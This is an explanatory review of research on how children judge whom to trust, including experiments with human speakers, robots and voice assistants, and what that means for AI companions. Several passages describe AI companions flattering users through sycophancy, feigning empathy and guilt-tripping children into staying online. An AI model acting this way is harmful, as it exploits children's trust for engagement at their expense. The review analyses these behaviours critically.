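# How children decide whether to trust AI companions, and what makes that trust exploitable

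## AI companions and what it means for a child to trust one

An AI companion is a chatbot, app or toy that serves as a friend, a source of emotional support or a partner in role-play. Some apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed to be companions. Other products become companions because of how people use them. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, citing the regulator Ofcom, reports that 9% of UK chatbot users aged 8 to 17 have used one for company or as someone to talk to.

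*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) distinguishes trustworthiness, meaning a system's actual qualities, from trust, meaning how people perceive those qualities. Whether a child should rely on an AI companion depends on its actual qualities, but children decide based on what they notice about it. Developmental psychologists have spent more than twenty years measuring which signs children use to decide whom to believe, first with human speakers and later, using the same methods, with robots and chatbots.

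### Companions, assistants and robots

eSafety's *Talking to machines*, a report from Australia's online safety regulator, draws the usual line. Companies present AI companions as sources of connection, friendship and emotional support. They present AI assistants, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, as tools for doing tasks, finding information and learning. A social robot is a physical robot that interacts with people through speech, gaze or gesture, like the small humanoid NAO that appears in many child studies. A plush toy with a language model behind its speaker is a companion with a body.

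The line between companion and assistant is blurry in practice. A twelve-year-old might open a chatbot for help with fractions, then tell it that nobody sat with her at lunch. The product and its marketing are the same, but she is now confiding in it, and she may come back tomorrow to do so again. In eSafety's early 2026 survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, half of those who had used an assistant had used it for a personal or social reason, such as getting advice about a situation or chatting about their feelings. Virginia's legislative commission on technology (JCOTS) concluded in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that the distinction is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features that both kinds of product can have.

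Estimates of how many children use AI companions also depend greatly on the definition. Only 8% of the children in eSafety's survey had used one, while *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) puts the figure for UK teenagers at around 79%. The two surveys differ in country and age range, but most of the gap is probably because McStay's team counted general chatbots as companions, and most of their respondents named ChatGPT. A definition based on how children use a tool, as well as what it was designed for, fits their behaviour better.

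### How a companion is made

Today's AI companions typically run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Training on text alone produces fluent writing but no consistent character. Developers then ask people to rate or compare the model's replies, and adjust the model to give more of the kinds of reply people prefer. This makes chatbots more helpful and polite, but it also reinforces anything else the raters like, including agreement. This is one way models develop sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

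An AI companion's character comes from a persona, a written description of its name, history and manner of speaking that the software gives the model along with the user's messages. Changing a few lines of the persona can turn a patient tutor into a teasing best friend without changing the model. Memory usually comes from separate software that stores details from earlier chats, such as a dog's name or the date of an exam. The software adds these details to the text the model receives, so the companion seems to the child like a friend who remembered.

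*The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025), a UNICEF interview about Firmino's research on more than 100 AI companions, describes features that companies add to them. Users can choose a companion's face and temperament. Some companions send texts, voice notes or "selfies" without prompting, and describe themselves as having emotions. Users can also buy their companions virtual flowers, chocolates or cars.

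The gifts are a sign of the company's commercial interest in the friendship. A company that makes money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising generally gains when people stay longer and return more often. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026) objects to in-app advertising because the advertisements appear in conversations where the user expects intimacy and validation. This incentive does not prove harm. JCOTS lists sycophancy, human-like design, the prolonging of conversations and weak ways of ending them as features associated with emotional risk, but it found little scientific evidence that any of them causes harm across a whole population.

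### Seeing a person, believing and confiding

Many of these features encourage anthropomorphism, the attribution of human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies of children and chatbots. It starts from an older psychological theory that people see human qualities in a thing because human minds are what they know best, because they want to predict what it will do, or because they want company. A chatbot's voice and backstory lead a child to apply what they know about people to it. Help that adjusts to the child's progress seems to come from a teacher with intentions, and steady encouragement appeals to a child who wants a friend.

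An AI companion does not need to look human. Ten of the 35 studies involved designs such as penguins, friendly trees and cartoon cats, and the reviewers concluded that well-coordinated speech and movement can matter more than looks. But only three of the studies were purely quantitative, and most lasted for one session or a few, so the review is a good guide to what researchers noticed but gives poor evidence of how strongly any single feature works.

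Trust differs from anthropomorphism and comes in two kinds. Epistemic trust means relying on an informant's statements to be true. A nine-year-old shows epistemic trust when she asks a chatbot how many hearts an octopus has and copies the answer into a school project without checking it. Social trust means relying on someone's goodwill. The same child shows social trust if she tells the chatbot about her parents' quarrels and expects kindness and discretion.

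Both turn up in a survey of 1,009 UK users aged 13 to 18, which Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) summarises. Of these teenagers, 53% had moderate to complete trust in the information and advice they got from AI companions, and 52% had confided something important or serious to one at least once. Yet 77% thought it false that AI companions can feel. Since 77 and 52 add up to 129, at least 29% of the respondents must have denied that the machine feels and confided in it anyway. Knowing what the thing is does not stop a teenager from treating it as a confidant. (Confiding is an imperfect measure of social trust, since people also confide in diaries, and these users valued being able to express themselves without criticism.)

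### How psychologists measure selective trust

Selective trust means believing some informants more than others based on signs about them. An informant is any person or thing that tells the child something. *Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004) reports an early version of what became the standard experiment, run with 3- and 4-year-olds. *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) describes another version in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

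The child watches four short films of two women at a table, one in a pink shirt and one in a yellow shirt. In each film, a man puts a familiar object between them and asks each woman what it is. One woman is always right and the other is always wrong, for example calling a brush a plate. After each film, the experimenter asks the child to name the object, to confirm that the child knows the word. After all four films, the experimenter asks which woman was not very good at answering.

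Next the man brings out something most children cannot name, such as a rubber squeegee. Before either woman speaks, the experimenter asks the child which of them they would like to ask about it, which researchers call the "ask" question. The film then continues. One woman calls the object a "toma", the other calls it a "gobi", and the experimenter asks the child what it is called. This "endorse" question measures which woman the child believes. Each child answers both questions for four unfamiliar objects. The woman in pink is accurate for half the children and the woman in yellow for the other half, so a preference for one colour cannot produce the result.

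The researchers then compare the answers with chance. A child who picked at random would side with the accurate woman on two trials out of four on average, but would side with her on at least three 5 times in 16. One child's score therefore means very little, so researchers look at the average of a group. In one part of *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, for example, 48 preschoolers heard two speakers who differed only in how sure they sounded. The children sided with the confident speaker on 2.35 trials out of 4, or 58.8%. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in thirty, so the preference is probably real, but it is slight, since about two choices in five went the other way.

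Experimenters can use the same procedure to test different signs that might lead children to trust a speaker. In *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types* (2025), preschoolers watched one teacher give praise and rewards while another gave neutral feedback. They then answered the same questions about which teacher they would ask about new objects and whose answers they would accept. Other experiments replace one or both speakers with a robot or a voice assistant. Because everything else stays the same, a difference in the children's choices suggests that the changed sign affected them.

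By age 5, many children consider how reliable a speaker is when deciding what to believe. They might instead simply pay more attention to a speaker whose words match what they see, and so learn more from that speaker. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested this possibility by revealing the speakers' accuracy last. Two speakers first told 42 five-year-olds that different objects were the "Mido". The children then saw one speaker name familiar things correctly and the other name them wrongly, too late for extra attention to the accurate speaker to have helped. Even so, 29 of the 42 chose the accurate speaker's object, and 16 of those 29 gave the speakers' reliability as their reason.

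For research on AI companions, the larger weakness of the two-speaker design is that it makes the child choose. A child who prefers one speaker to another may not trust either of them much, and a child using a chatbot at home often has no second speaker to prefer. Single-informant experiments, which record whether a child acts on one speaker's claim, come closer to that situation. Jaswal and colleagues (2010), in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, had an adult mislead 3-year-olds about where a sticker was. She told some children the wrong location and marked it with an arrow for others. All of them searched in the wrong place at first. The children who saw the arrow quickly learned to look in the other location, while those who heard the spoken claim kept being fooled. Three-year-olds who can tell a good informant from a bad one when both are present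 may still find it hard to doubt what a single speaker tells them.

### Exploitable trust and manipulation

A sign helps a child decide whom to trust as long as it usually accompanies the quality it indicates. People who sound sure often know what they are talking about, and people who give patient attention often care, partly because attention takes time. A child's trust is exploitable when it grows in response to signs that someone or something can produce without having the quality they normally indicate.

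Language models can easily produce both of these signs. Firmino and Vosloo point out that companions generate false information with apparent confidence, and that technical improvements can reduce such errors but not eliminate them. McStay uses the term "emulated empathy" for signs of care. A 2026 technical standard on the subject, from a working group he chaired, distinguishes weak empathy, which means detecting and responding to a person's emotional state without feeling anything, from the strong human kind, which adds feeling and a sense of responsibility. A system emulates empathy when it has only the weak kind but its makers make it appear to have the strong kind. This is a problem whether or not a machine could ever feel anything, because a line in a persona can make "I missed you" appear on every user's screen every morning, regardless of what is happening inside the model.

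Adults respond to the same signs. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of AI personality that was not about children, identifies competence, warmth and anthropomorphism as the main drivers of trust in AI agents, and warns that anthropomorphism also fosters misplaced trust. Competence can mislead too, although it seems the safest of the three because a record of right answers is hard to fake. A chatbot that has been right about spelling all term has earned some trust about spelling, but a child who then trusts its advice about a friend who has stopped eating is relying on a record that doesn't cover that kind of advice.

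Exploitable trust does not always lead to harm. A companion's warm manner may help a shy child get through reading practice. A chatbot that gives a tired child true reasons to go to bed is using ordinary persuasion, because the child can weigh the reasons or ask a parent about them. Manipulation, by contrast, works through a false or empty sign, or through pressure that the child cannot easily notice and weigh, and it steers the child towards something that serves another party at the child's expense. If a child types "goodnight" and the companion replies that it will be sad and alone, the child stays online because of a feeling that nobody has grounds to believe in, and the company gains from the longer session. JCOTS similarly defines "dark patterns" as deceptive and manipulative design features that put user engagement above user well-being.

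A machine can manipulate a child without intending to, since one can judge manipulation by how the influence works and whom it benefits. The boundary is still open to dispute. A robot that pretends to be sad to get a child to brush her teeth deceives her for her own good, and some people would call that manipulation too. Firmino and Vosloo report a UNICEF recommendation that focuses on the outcome and would prohibit any AI system that "manipulates or persuades" children with harmful results. An experiment in which a child changes an answer after hearing a robot's answer is evidence of influence, but calling it manipulation requires further facts about the method and who benefits.

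### Which children the evidence covers

The research covers ages 3 to 17, approximately and unevenly. Most laboratory work on selective trust involves children aged 3 to 8, because children's ability to judge whom to trust changes fast in those years. Most of the companion users studied are 10 to 17. The studies in Jayathilake and Ma's review fall partly between these two groups. Of the 35 studies, 21 included 12-year-olds, and few included 17-year-olds or children under 6.

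No single study connects the laboratory research on young children's trust to teenagers' long relationships with AI companions. A 4-year-old choosing between two speakers' made-up words, "toma" and "gobi", has nothing at stake, has just met both speakers and will never see them again. A 15-year-old may have talked to the same companion every night for months about things she has told nobody else. She knows far more about machines than the 4-year-old does, but she has also given the companion far more personal information it can use. The laboratory results are good evidence about which signs young children respond to, but weaker evidence about how much those signs matter to a teenager in a long relationship with a chatbot.

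## Experiments with human speakers: accuracy, confidence and kindness

### Past accuracy

In *Trust in Testimony*, only the 3- and 4-year-olds who could identify, across two tasks, which speaker had been reliable or unreliable went on to prefer the accurate speaker's new words. Children who could not consistently do this accepted new words from either speaker. A wrong answer may do little to reduce a child's trust in a speaker unless the child also forms a judgement about that person.

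Real speakers are rarely always right or always wrong, so Pasquini and colleagues varied how often each woman in their films named the familiar objects correctly. A child could deal with a mixed record by trusting anyone who has ever been right, by distrusting anyone who has ever been wrong, or by keeping some sort of count. If one woman gets three out of four objects right and the other gets none, a child who distrusts anyone who has erred has no reason to prefer either woman, but a child who keeps count has reason to prefer the first.

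The first experiment tested 41 children on three pairings, and the second tested 57 other children on two. The table shows the share of trials on which they accepted the name that the more accurate woman gave an unfamiliar object (chance is 50%).

| Familiar objects each woman named correctly | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (first experiment) | 50% | 80% |
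| 75% and 0% (second experiment) | 55% | 69% |
| 75% and 25% | 51% | 62% |

Three-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman only if she had made no mistakes. If she had made even one error in four, they no longer preferred her to a woman who had been wrong every time. Some of the younger children objected when the experimenter asked which woman was "not very good" at answering, because they thought neither was good.

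Four-year-olds believed the more accurate woman more often in every pairing. In the first experiment, they could have done this with two crude rules, trusting people who are always right and distrusting people who are always wrong. The researchers therefore added a pairing where neither rule helps, in which one woman had been right three times and the other once. Four-year-olds did only slightly better than chance in this pairing, believing the more accurate woman 62% of the time. When the experimenter asked whom they would like to consult, they picked her 53% of the time, which is no better than chance.

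It is unclear whether 4-year-olds count a speaker's errors or estimate the share of answers that are wrong, since both methods would lead to the same preferences here. Pasquini and colleagues proposed testing this by comparing someone who was right four times out of eight with someone who was wrong four times out of four. Both have made four errors, so a child who only counts errors should have no preference between them. The two methods would lead to very different judgments of an informant that a child consults every day. A chatbot that is right 98% of the time will have made about 20 mistakes by its thousandth answer, more than a classmate who guesses at ten questions.

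Pasquini and colleagues also tested whether children need to understand how people come to be wrong before they can trust them less for it. In the first experiment, each child opened a crayon box, found birthday candles inside, then said what a friend who had never seen the box would expect to find. Children who answered "candles" did not yet seem to grasp that a person can believe something false. Once the researchers controlled for age, scores on this task did not predict whom a child trusted. The 18 children who got every question on it wrong still favoured the accurate woman when her record was perfect. The task was hard even for the 4-year-olds, so understanding false beliefs and judging whom to trust may be more closely linked than this suggests. Still, it seems a young child can trust a speaker less for an error without any settled idea of whether she was joking, lying or mistaken.

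### Confidence

A speaker takes time to build a record of accuracy, but a listener can hear confidence in the first sentence. People show it with phrases such as "I know", a steady voice and a nod. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) cites experiments in which children as young as 2 copied an adult who looked sure more readily than one who looked unsure. In *Turning Believers into Skeptics* (Jaswal and Malone, 2007), an adult gave 3-year-olds surprising names for objects, such as calling a key-like object a spoon. The children were less willing to go along with her when she hedged.

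In *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?*, Juteau, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) tested whether children who hear someone sound sure conclude that she is knowledgeable in general or only that she knows this particular thing. They had 51 children aged 4 and 5 watch two women, one sounding sure and the other hesitant, name pictures that the children could not see. The women then gave conflicting names for unfamiliar objects, and for about half of the children the sure woman became hesitant and the hesitant one became sure. Children sided with whoever sounded sure at that moment on an average of 3.65 trials out of 5. It made little difference whether she had been sure all along (3.75) or hesitant before (3.55), though with so few children the experiment could have missed a modest effect. On the first trial after the swap, 81% of children chose the newly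 confident woman.

So children don't seem to go on believing a speaker merely because she sounded confident earlier. That gives them some protection, but it also means that a speaker can win their trust anew each time she sounds confident.

Adults trust a speaker less when her confidence turns out to be misplaced. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and after an error the less confident witness could seem more believable. Calibration is the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often she is right. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (Tenney and colleagues, 2011) compared adults with 5- and 6-year-olds, and Birch and colleagues describe one of the stories used in that study. Two witnesses saw someone hit a ball through a window, and each was certain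 that a different boy had done it. Both were also certain, correctly, that the day was sunny. One was certain that the ball was red, while the other thought it was maybe blue.

At first, adults and children alike tended to believe the witness who had been certain about everything. The experimenter then revealed that the ball was white, so both witnesses had been wrong about it, but only one had been sure. Adults then switched to the witness who had hedged, while children kept believing the certain one. In a further experiment, adults who had to do a second task at the same time also failed to consider how well each witness's confidence matched their accuracy. This suggests that the children's difficulty came at least partly from the mental effort involved.

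Children do better when the confident speaker is plainly wrong and the other speaker is plainly right. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, 48 of the 96 children first heard one woman say confidently that whales live in the ground, while another guessed, with a shrug, that they live in the water. After four such pairs of claims, the women disagreed about animals that few children know, such as the lanternfish, with the first woman still confident and the second still hesitant. The children sided with the confident woman on 40.5% of trials, compared with 58.8% among children who knew nothing of either woman's record. The younger half, up to about 5 years and 1 month, sided with her 49% of the time, and the older half 32%.

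Forgetting does not explain the younger children's indecision. When the experimenter asked afterwards which woman had been right, 35 of the 48 children answered correctly, and those who did not came from both age groups. Perhaps the younger children had not yet learned that a speaker's past accuracy is better evidence than her confidence, or perhaps they knew this but found the confidence hard to ignore. The confident woman's mistakes were easy to notice because they were about familiar animals such as whales, ducks, cows and frogs. Children can hold an error against a speaker only if they notice it, and outside the experiment they may miss errors because they mostly ask questions they can't answer themselves.

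Birch and colleagues gave children another way to notice misplaced confidence by letting them see whether the speaker had grounds for it. In one experiment, 84 children aged 4 to 8 watched two women say what was in a series of boxes. Both women sounded certain, but only one had looked inside. When the women later disagreed about the names of strange animals that both could see, the children sided 58% of the time with the woman who had looked in the boxes, and 73% of them judged her the smarter of the two. Even the 4-year-olds tended to favor her. The preference is reliable but small, about the same size as children's preference for confident speakers.

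Another experiment repeated the procedure with two hesitant women and 76 children aged 5 to 8. One woman had seen inside the boxes. The other had not, so her hesitation was reasonable. The children did not prefer the woman with good reason to hesitate, and 7- and 8-year-olds did no better than 5- and 6-year-olds. Birch and colleagues caution that this is a null result, and that someone who hesitates after looking may have had a poor view. They also discuss a study by Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil that found a similar pattern. In that study, one speaker gave an exact number for all the leaves on all the trees in the world, and the other explained that nobody could know it. Children did not call the second speaker the better expert until about age 9.

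Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, tested calibration with a machine that lit up and played music when certain blocks touched it. In their first experiment, an informant told 296 adults which of two blocks worked, saying either that she knew or that she was guessing. In one version, her block then failed all six times and the other block worked every time. When she came back and said that she knew about a new pair of blocks, adults were less likely to follow her if she had claimed to know the first time than if she had said she was guessing. When the results were less clear-cut and she might just have been unlucky, they gave her the benefit of the doubt.

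Four-year-olds in the later experiments behaved differently, and their choices best fit a model based on an informant's past accuracy but not calibration. Three-year-olds showed only limited signs of tracking even accuracy. Gelpí and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kushnir and Koenig which suggests that 4-year-olds do consider calibration. The children in it would learn from someone who had earlier admitted ignorance but not from someone who had been confidently wrong.

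The results probably disagree because one task demands more of the child than the other. In the box experiment, children could see four times, while the woman was speaking, that she had no grounds for her certainty. In the story of the broken window, they had to learn of one mistake afterwards, remember how sure each witness had sounded about it, and revise an opinion they had already given. Talking with a chatbot is usually more like the story. Even the box experiment needed some help to work, because children in the pilot made excuses for the confident woman, such as that she must have peeked.

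A speaker who wants a young child to believe them therefore has little to lose by sounding confident. Confidence wins some belief straight away and damages the speaker's credibility only if the child catches the mistake. Children as old as 8 gave speakers no measurable credit for honestly expressing doubt.

### Kindness and familiarity

A speaker's kindness is weak evidence that she is knowledgeable but better evidence that she is honest, and children use it before they understand much about lying. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The Moral, Epistemic, and Mindreading Components of Children's Vigilance towards Deception*, found that even 3-year-olds preferred the word of a benevolent speaker to that of a malevolent one. Children did not understand until age 4 that what a known liar tells them is false. At around the same age, they began to recognise lies from someone they knew intended to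 deceive them, and they kept improving over the next two years. A 3-year-old's preference for kind informants therefore cannot rest on much reasoning about who might deceive her.

Landrum, Mills and Johnston (2013), in *When Do Children Trust the Expert?*, tested how preschoolers weigh kindness against expertise. The children first heard conflicting claims from two experts, only one of whom had expertise in the subject at hand. Five-year-olds sided with the relevant expert more often than 3-year-olds did. When the researchers then made some experts nice and others mean, children often chose a nice expert in the wrong subject over a mean expert in the right one. In the last experiment, the nice informant had no expertise at all. Preschoolers still accepted his claims over those of a mean expert, and they credited him with knowledge, so his kindness affected more than their view of his intentions.

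It is hard to tell from this whether kindness attracted the children or meanness put them off. This matters for AI companions because few of them are mean. A child with a companion compares something very warm with people who are moderately warm, tired or busy, so an experiment that compares nice speakers with mean ones may exaggerate the effect of the extra warmth.

Familiarity is a related sign, and harder to fake quickly because it comes from time spent together. In *Choosing Your Informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) tested 61 children aged 3 to 5 with a teacher they knew and one they did not. At first, all the age groups preferred to ask the familiar teacher and to believe her. The children then watched one teacher name common objects correctly and the other name them incorrectly. Three-year-olds hardly changed their preferences, whichever teacher had made the mistakes. Four- and 5-year-olds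 did change theirs, and the 5-year-olds in particular lost much of their preference for the familiar teacher if she had been wrong.

Juteau and colleagues list other signs that sway preschoolers but have little to do with knowledge, including an attractive face and a shared accent. But people who talk like a child's family are often people who look after her, and in that respect trusting a shared accent resembles trusting a teacher she knows.

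### How the weights change with age

Each experiment of this kind involves a few dozen children, so pooling the results helps. In *The Role of Epistemic and Social Characteristics in Children's Selective Trust*, Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) carried out three meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) covering children aged 3 to 6. One pooled experiments in which the informants differed in knowledge, for instance in past accuracy, and another pooled experiments in which they differed in social qualities such as kindness or familiarity. Children favoured the more knowledgeable informant and the one with the more appealing social qualities, and both effects were medium to large. Four-year-olds responded to knowledge more strongly than 3-year-olds did.

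The remaining meta-analysis covered experiments in which children chose between a knowledgeable but socially unappealing informant and an appealing but less knowledgeable one. Three-year-olds had no consistent preference, while children aged 4 to 6 preferred the more knowledgeable informant. This suggests that warmth still matters to children as they grow up, but that from about age 4 they usually favor the more knowledgeable speaker if they have good evidence that the warm one knows less.

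That seems to conflict with the finding that preschoolers believed a kind but ignorant speaker over a mean expert. One likely reason is how the children learned what the speaker knew. A child who has just heard someone call a ball a dog has seen the incompetence for herself, but she has to take a title such as "expert" on trust. Meanness may also be a special case because, unlike an unfamiliar face or a foreign accent, it gives a child reason to suspect that an expert will not share what he knows. Culture seems to matter too, since Gelpí and colleagues cite research in which the weight children gave to such cues varied by country as well as by age.

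These weights may not hold when a child has only one speaker to go by. Gelpí and colleagues cite studies in which young children accepted claims from a person with a poor record when a better source was missing or hard to consult. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* (Mou, Mu and colleagues, 2025) studied trust in a single speaker when more was at stake than an object's name. Its two experiments each involved 60 children aged 3 to 6 in a real kindergarten in China.

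An assistant played with a child, took a phone call and left the room. A minute later a stranger came in and began to play. The stranger claimed to know the child's parents and gave their names, correctly for some children and wrongly for others. Then came some flattery and an invitation to fetch a gift from a car outside. The stranger was a woman in the first experiment and a man in the second. Adding the two experiments together gives these numbers of children who agreed to go:

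| | Stranger gave the right names | Stranger gave the wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 3 to 4 | 18 of 31 | 19 of 29 |
| Ages 5 to 6 | 11 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The younger children went with the stranger about as often whether the names were right or wrong. The older children were far more careful. Almost all refused a stranger who had the names wrong, but more than a third went with one who had them right. The difference was clear for the female stranger (7 of 15 went when she had the names right, against 1 of 15 when she had them wrong) but too small to be sure of for the male one (4 against 1).

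The older children did well at selective trust, because they checked what the stranger told them against what they knew and acted on the result. Their mistake was to treat accuracy about one fact as a sign of good intentions. Anyone can find out a mother's name, so knowing it is poor evidence that a person means well. An AI companion that brings up a detail from an earlier chat has the same kind of accuracy.

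The setting limits how far these results generalize. Mou and colleagues point out that the children may have assumed any adult inside the kindergarten was a member of staff, and that Chinese etiquette discourages refusing outright. Nearly all the children who refused had been taught about strangers, compared with a minority of those who left. But the researchers did not assign that teaching at random, and they report the comparison for all ages together, so it may partly reflect differences between 3-year-olds and 6-year-olds.

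### A model of knowledge and intent

Accuracy, confidence and kindness can all be evidence of whether an informant knows the answer and whether she wants the child to have it. *Epistemic Trust* (Shafto, Eaves, Navarro and Perfors, 2012) turned this idea into a computational model. The learner in the model starts with some expectation of how knowledgeable and how helpful people are. She then revises both by Bayes' rule, shifting belief towards the kind of person who would be most likely to say what she has just heard. A correct answer suggests that the speaker is knowledgeable and helpful. A wrong answer could come from ignorance or ill will, and learning that the speaker is mean makes ill will more likely.

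The model reproduced the main findings on accuracy, on familiar informants who turn out to be wrong, and on informants with bad intentions. It could also explain the change between ages 3 and 4 as a change in children's starting assumptions about how helpful other people are. A child who assumes that everybody is helpful can only attribute wrong answers to ignorance rather than bad intentions, however many she hears.

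A much simpler version shows how false signs lead a child astray. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted its numbers to children's answers. Suppose that an informant knows the answer to a question with probability *k*. If she knows it, she is helpful with probability *h* and tells the truth, and otherwise she gives a false answer. If she does not know, she guesses among *n* options and is right one time in *n*. The chance that the child hears a true answer is then

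*kh* + (1 − *k*)/*n*

When a question has two possible answers (*n* = 2) and the informant knows a great deal (*k* = 0.9), a child who believes that *h* is 0.9 expects a true answer with probability 0.81 + 0.05, or 0.86. If a warm manner has misled her and *h* is really 0.5, the probability is 0.45 + 0.05, or 0.50, which is no better than guessing. With two options and *h* at 0.5, the probability is 0.50 for every value of *k*, so expertise cannot make up for the missing goodwill. If *h* is lower still, expertise makes a true answer less likely. At *h* = 0.3, the well-informed informant tells the truth 32% of the time, while an informant who knows nothing is right 50% of the time by guessing.

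False confidence instead raises *k*, the child's estimate of how likely the informant is to know the answer. Suppose the child has no idea whether the informant knows, so *k* starts at 0.5, and then hears a very sure voice. How far *k* should rise depends on how well confidence usually tracks knowledge. In the model of Gelpí and colleagues, some informants have self-knowledge and sound sure only when they know the answer, while the rest sound sure or unsure at random. The model best fitted adults' choices in the first block experiment when about 80% of informants had self-knowledge. At that figure, ignoring slips of the tongue, informants sound sure 90% of the time when they know the answer (the 80%, plus half of the remaining 20%) and 10% of the time when they don't. Hearing a sure voice should therefore raise *k* from 0.5 to 0.9.

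With *h* at 0.9, the child again expects a true answer with probability 0.86. But if this informant sounds sure whether or not she knows the answer, her confidence isn't evidence of knowledge, and *k* is still 0.5. The real probability of a true answer is then 0.45 + 0.25, or 0.70.

False kindness does more damage than false confidence here, lowering the child's chance of a correct answer by 0.36 rather than 0.16. This is partly because there are only two options, so an ignorant informant guesses right half the time, while an unhelpful one who knows the answer never tells the truth. With ten options, guesses are right much less often, and the difference shrinks. The child then expects a 0.82 chance of a correct answer, but gets 0.46 if the kindness is false or 0.50 if the confidence is.

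The same arithmetic shows how much a child loses by ignoring calibration. Suppose two informants are honestly mistaken, but one sounded sure and the other hesitant. Someone with self-knowledge would not have sounded sure, so the first informant evidently lacks it, and the next time she sounds sure a careful listener should leave *k* at 0.5. The hesitant informant behaved as a person with self-knowledge would, so the chance that she has it rises from 80% to 89%, and her next confident answer should raise *k* to 0.94. A listener who ignores calibration puts *k* at 0.9 after a confident answer from either informant.

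Treating helpfulness as one fixed number per informant is the least realistic part of this model, as the stranger in the kindergarten illustrates. People can be truthful about everything except the matter in which they have an interest. Suppose an informant who knows all the answers tells the truth on 95 questions out of 100 and misleads the child on the five where the informant has something to gain. A child who kept a perfect count would put *h* at 0.95 and rely on that figure even in the five cases where the true value is zero.

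## Experiments with social robots

When an adult calls a ball a chair, a child can guess at a reason, having met other adults who were mistaken, joking or fibbing. Few children have comparable experience with robots. They might think a robot that gives a wrong answer is ignorant or faulty, which would give them a reason to doubt its next answer, or they might not consider the mistake worth remembering. Researchers have tested this by repeating the experiments that used two human speakers, replacing one or both speakers with robots.

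### Accurate and inaccurate machines

In an early version of these experiments, Danovitch and Alzahabi (2013) gave children aged 3 to 5 two computer informants, one that had been right about familiar objects and one that had been wrong. The children relied on the accurate one to learn about new objects. Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues (2019) summarise this study in *What? That's Not a Chair!* and argue that its findings might not carry over to robots, because people see a robot as more alive than a computer.

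Each child sat at a table with two NAO robots, Casey and Taylor, which looked and sounded the same. A research assistant in the room controlled both. One robot named a ball, a car, a dog and a plate correctly, and the other got all four wrong. The experimenter then brought out pairs of unfamiliar objects. Each robot called a different object in the pair a "ferber", and the experimenter asked the child to hand over the ferber. Over four such rounds, the children chose the accurate robot's object 70.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

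Two further tests gave no clear result. In one, each robot called a different object the "gilly", but the experimenter asked for the "cheena". A child who believed the accurate robot should have handed over the other object, but the children's choices were close to chance. In the other, the robots disagreed about where to put a basket of toys. About half of the children followed the accurate robot the first time, and only 4 of 17 did the second time. Geiskkovitch and colleagues did not count that as a reliable difference, though chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in twenty.

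The study included 17 children, two fewer than the researchers had calculated they needed, so its failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. The basket test is still worth repeating with more children, because following a robot's instruction is different from believing what it says. Geiskkovitch and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults said they trusted a malfunctioning robot less but still carried out its odd requests, including pouring orange juice into a plant.

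Larger experiments with 3-year-olds support the main result. *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots* (Brink and Wellman, 2018) gives an early account of them, and *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes the published version. Sixty children watched videos in which a woman asked two NAO robots, one purple and one orange, to name things such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear. One robot was always right and the other was always wrong. The children then preferred the accurate robot's names for new objects, much as 3-year-olds do with two human speakers when one has always been right.

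### Whether a machine must seem to think

Brink and Wellman also asked the children whether the robots could think for themselves and choose to move, abilities that psychologists call psychological agency. Children who credited the robots with more agency were more likely to favour the accurate one. A second experiment gave 47 other 3-year-olds a pair of faceless machines that looked a bit like plastic sea urchins. A hand pulled a string to make each machine speak, in the same robotic voice as before. These children could tell which machine had been right, but they did not consistently believe what it said about new objects.

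The researchers concluded that agency is a critical factor in whether young children trust a robot, but the evidence is suggestive, not strong. The sea urchins differed from the robots in several ways at once: they had no face or limbs, they did not interact with the woman, and somebody else had to set them off. A child who sees a hand pull a string might sensibly decide that the machine is playing a recording and has no knowledge to offer. The link between agency and trust in the first experiment is also only a correlation, and the children who saw minds in the robots may have been watching them more closely.

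Other studies suggest that children can trust an informant that has little agency, at least once they are a little older. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, randomly assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, just over 4 years old on average, to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or human. The children based their trust in the voice assistants on the assistants' past accuracy, just as they did with the robots, although a voice assistant has no face or limbs. Beliefs about agency still helped explain how much individual children trusted the voice assistants.

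In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested more directly how a robot's appearance affects trust. They ran the same experiment with NAO and then with Cozmo, a small robot that looks more like a toy truck than a person, and found the same pattern of trust in both robots. The 5-year-olds readily learned from NAO while correctly saying that it had mechanical insides. The 3-year-olds were as likely to say it had biological insides as mechanical ones.

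Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, looked for Brink and Wellman's correlation in children aged 4 to 7 but did not find it. Believing that a robot could think, or knew good from bad, did not influence how much these children trusted it overall, but believing that it knew the answers to a lot of questions did. Adults who saw more agency in the robot trusted it less.

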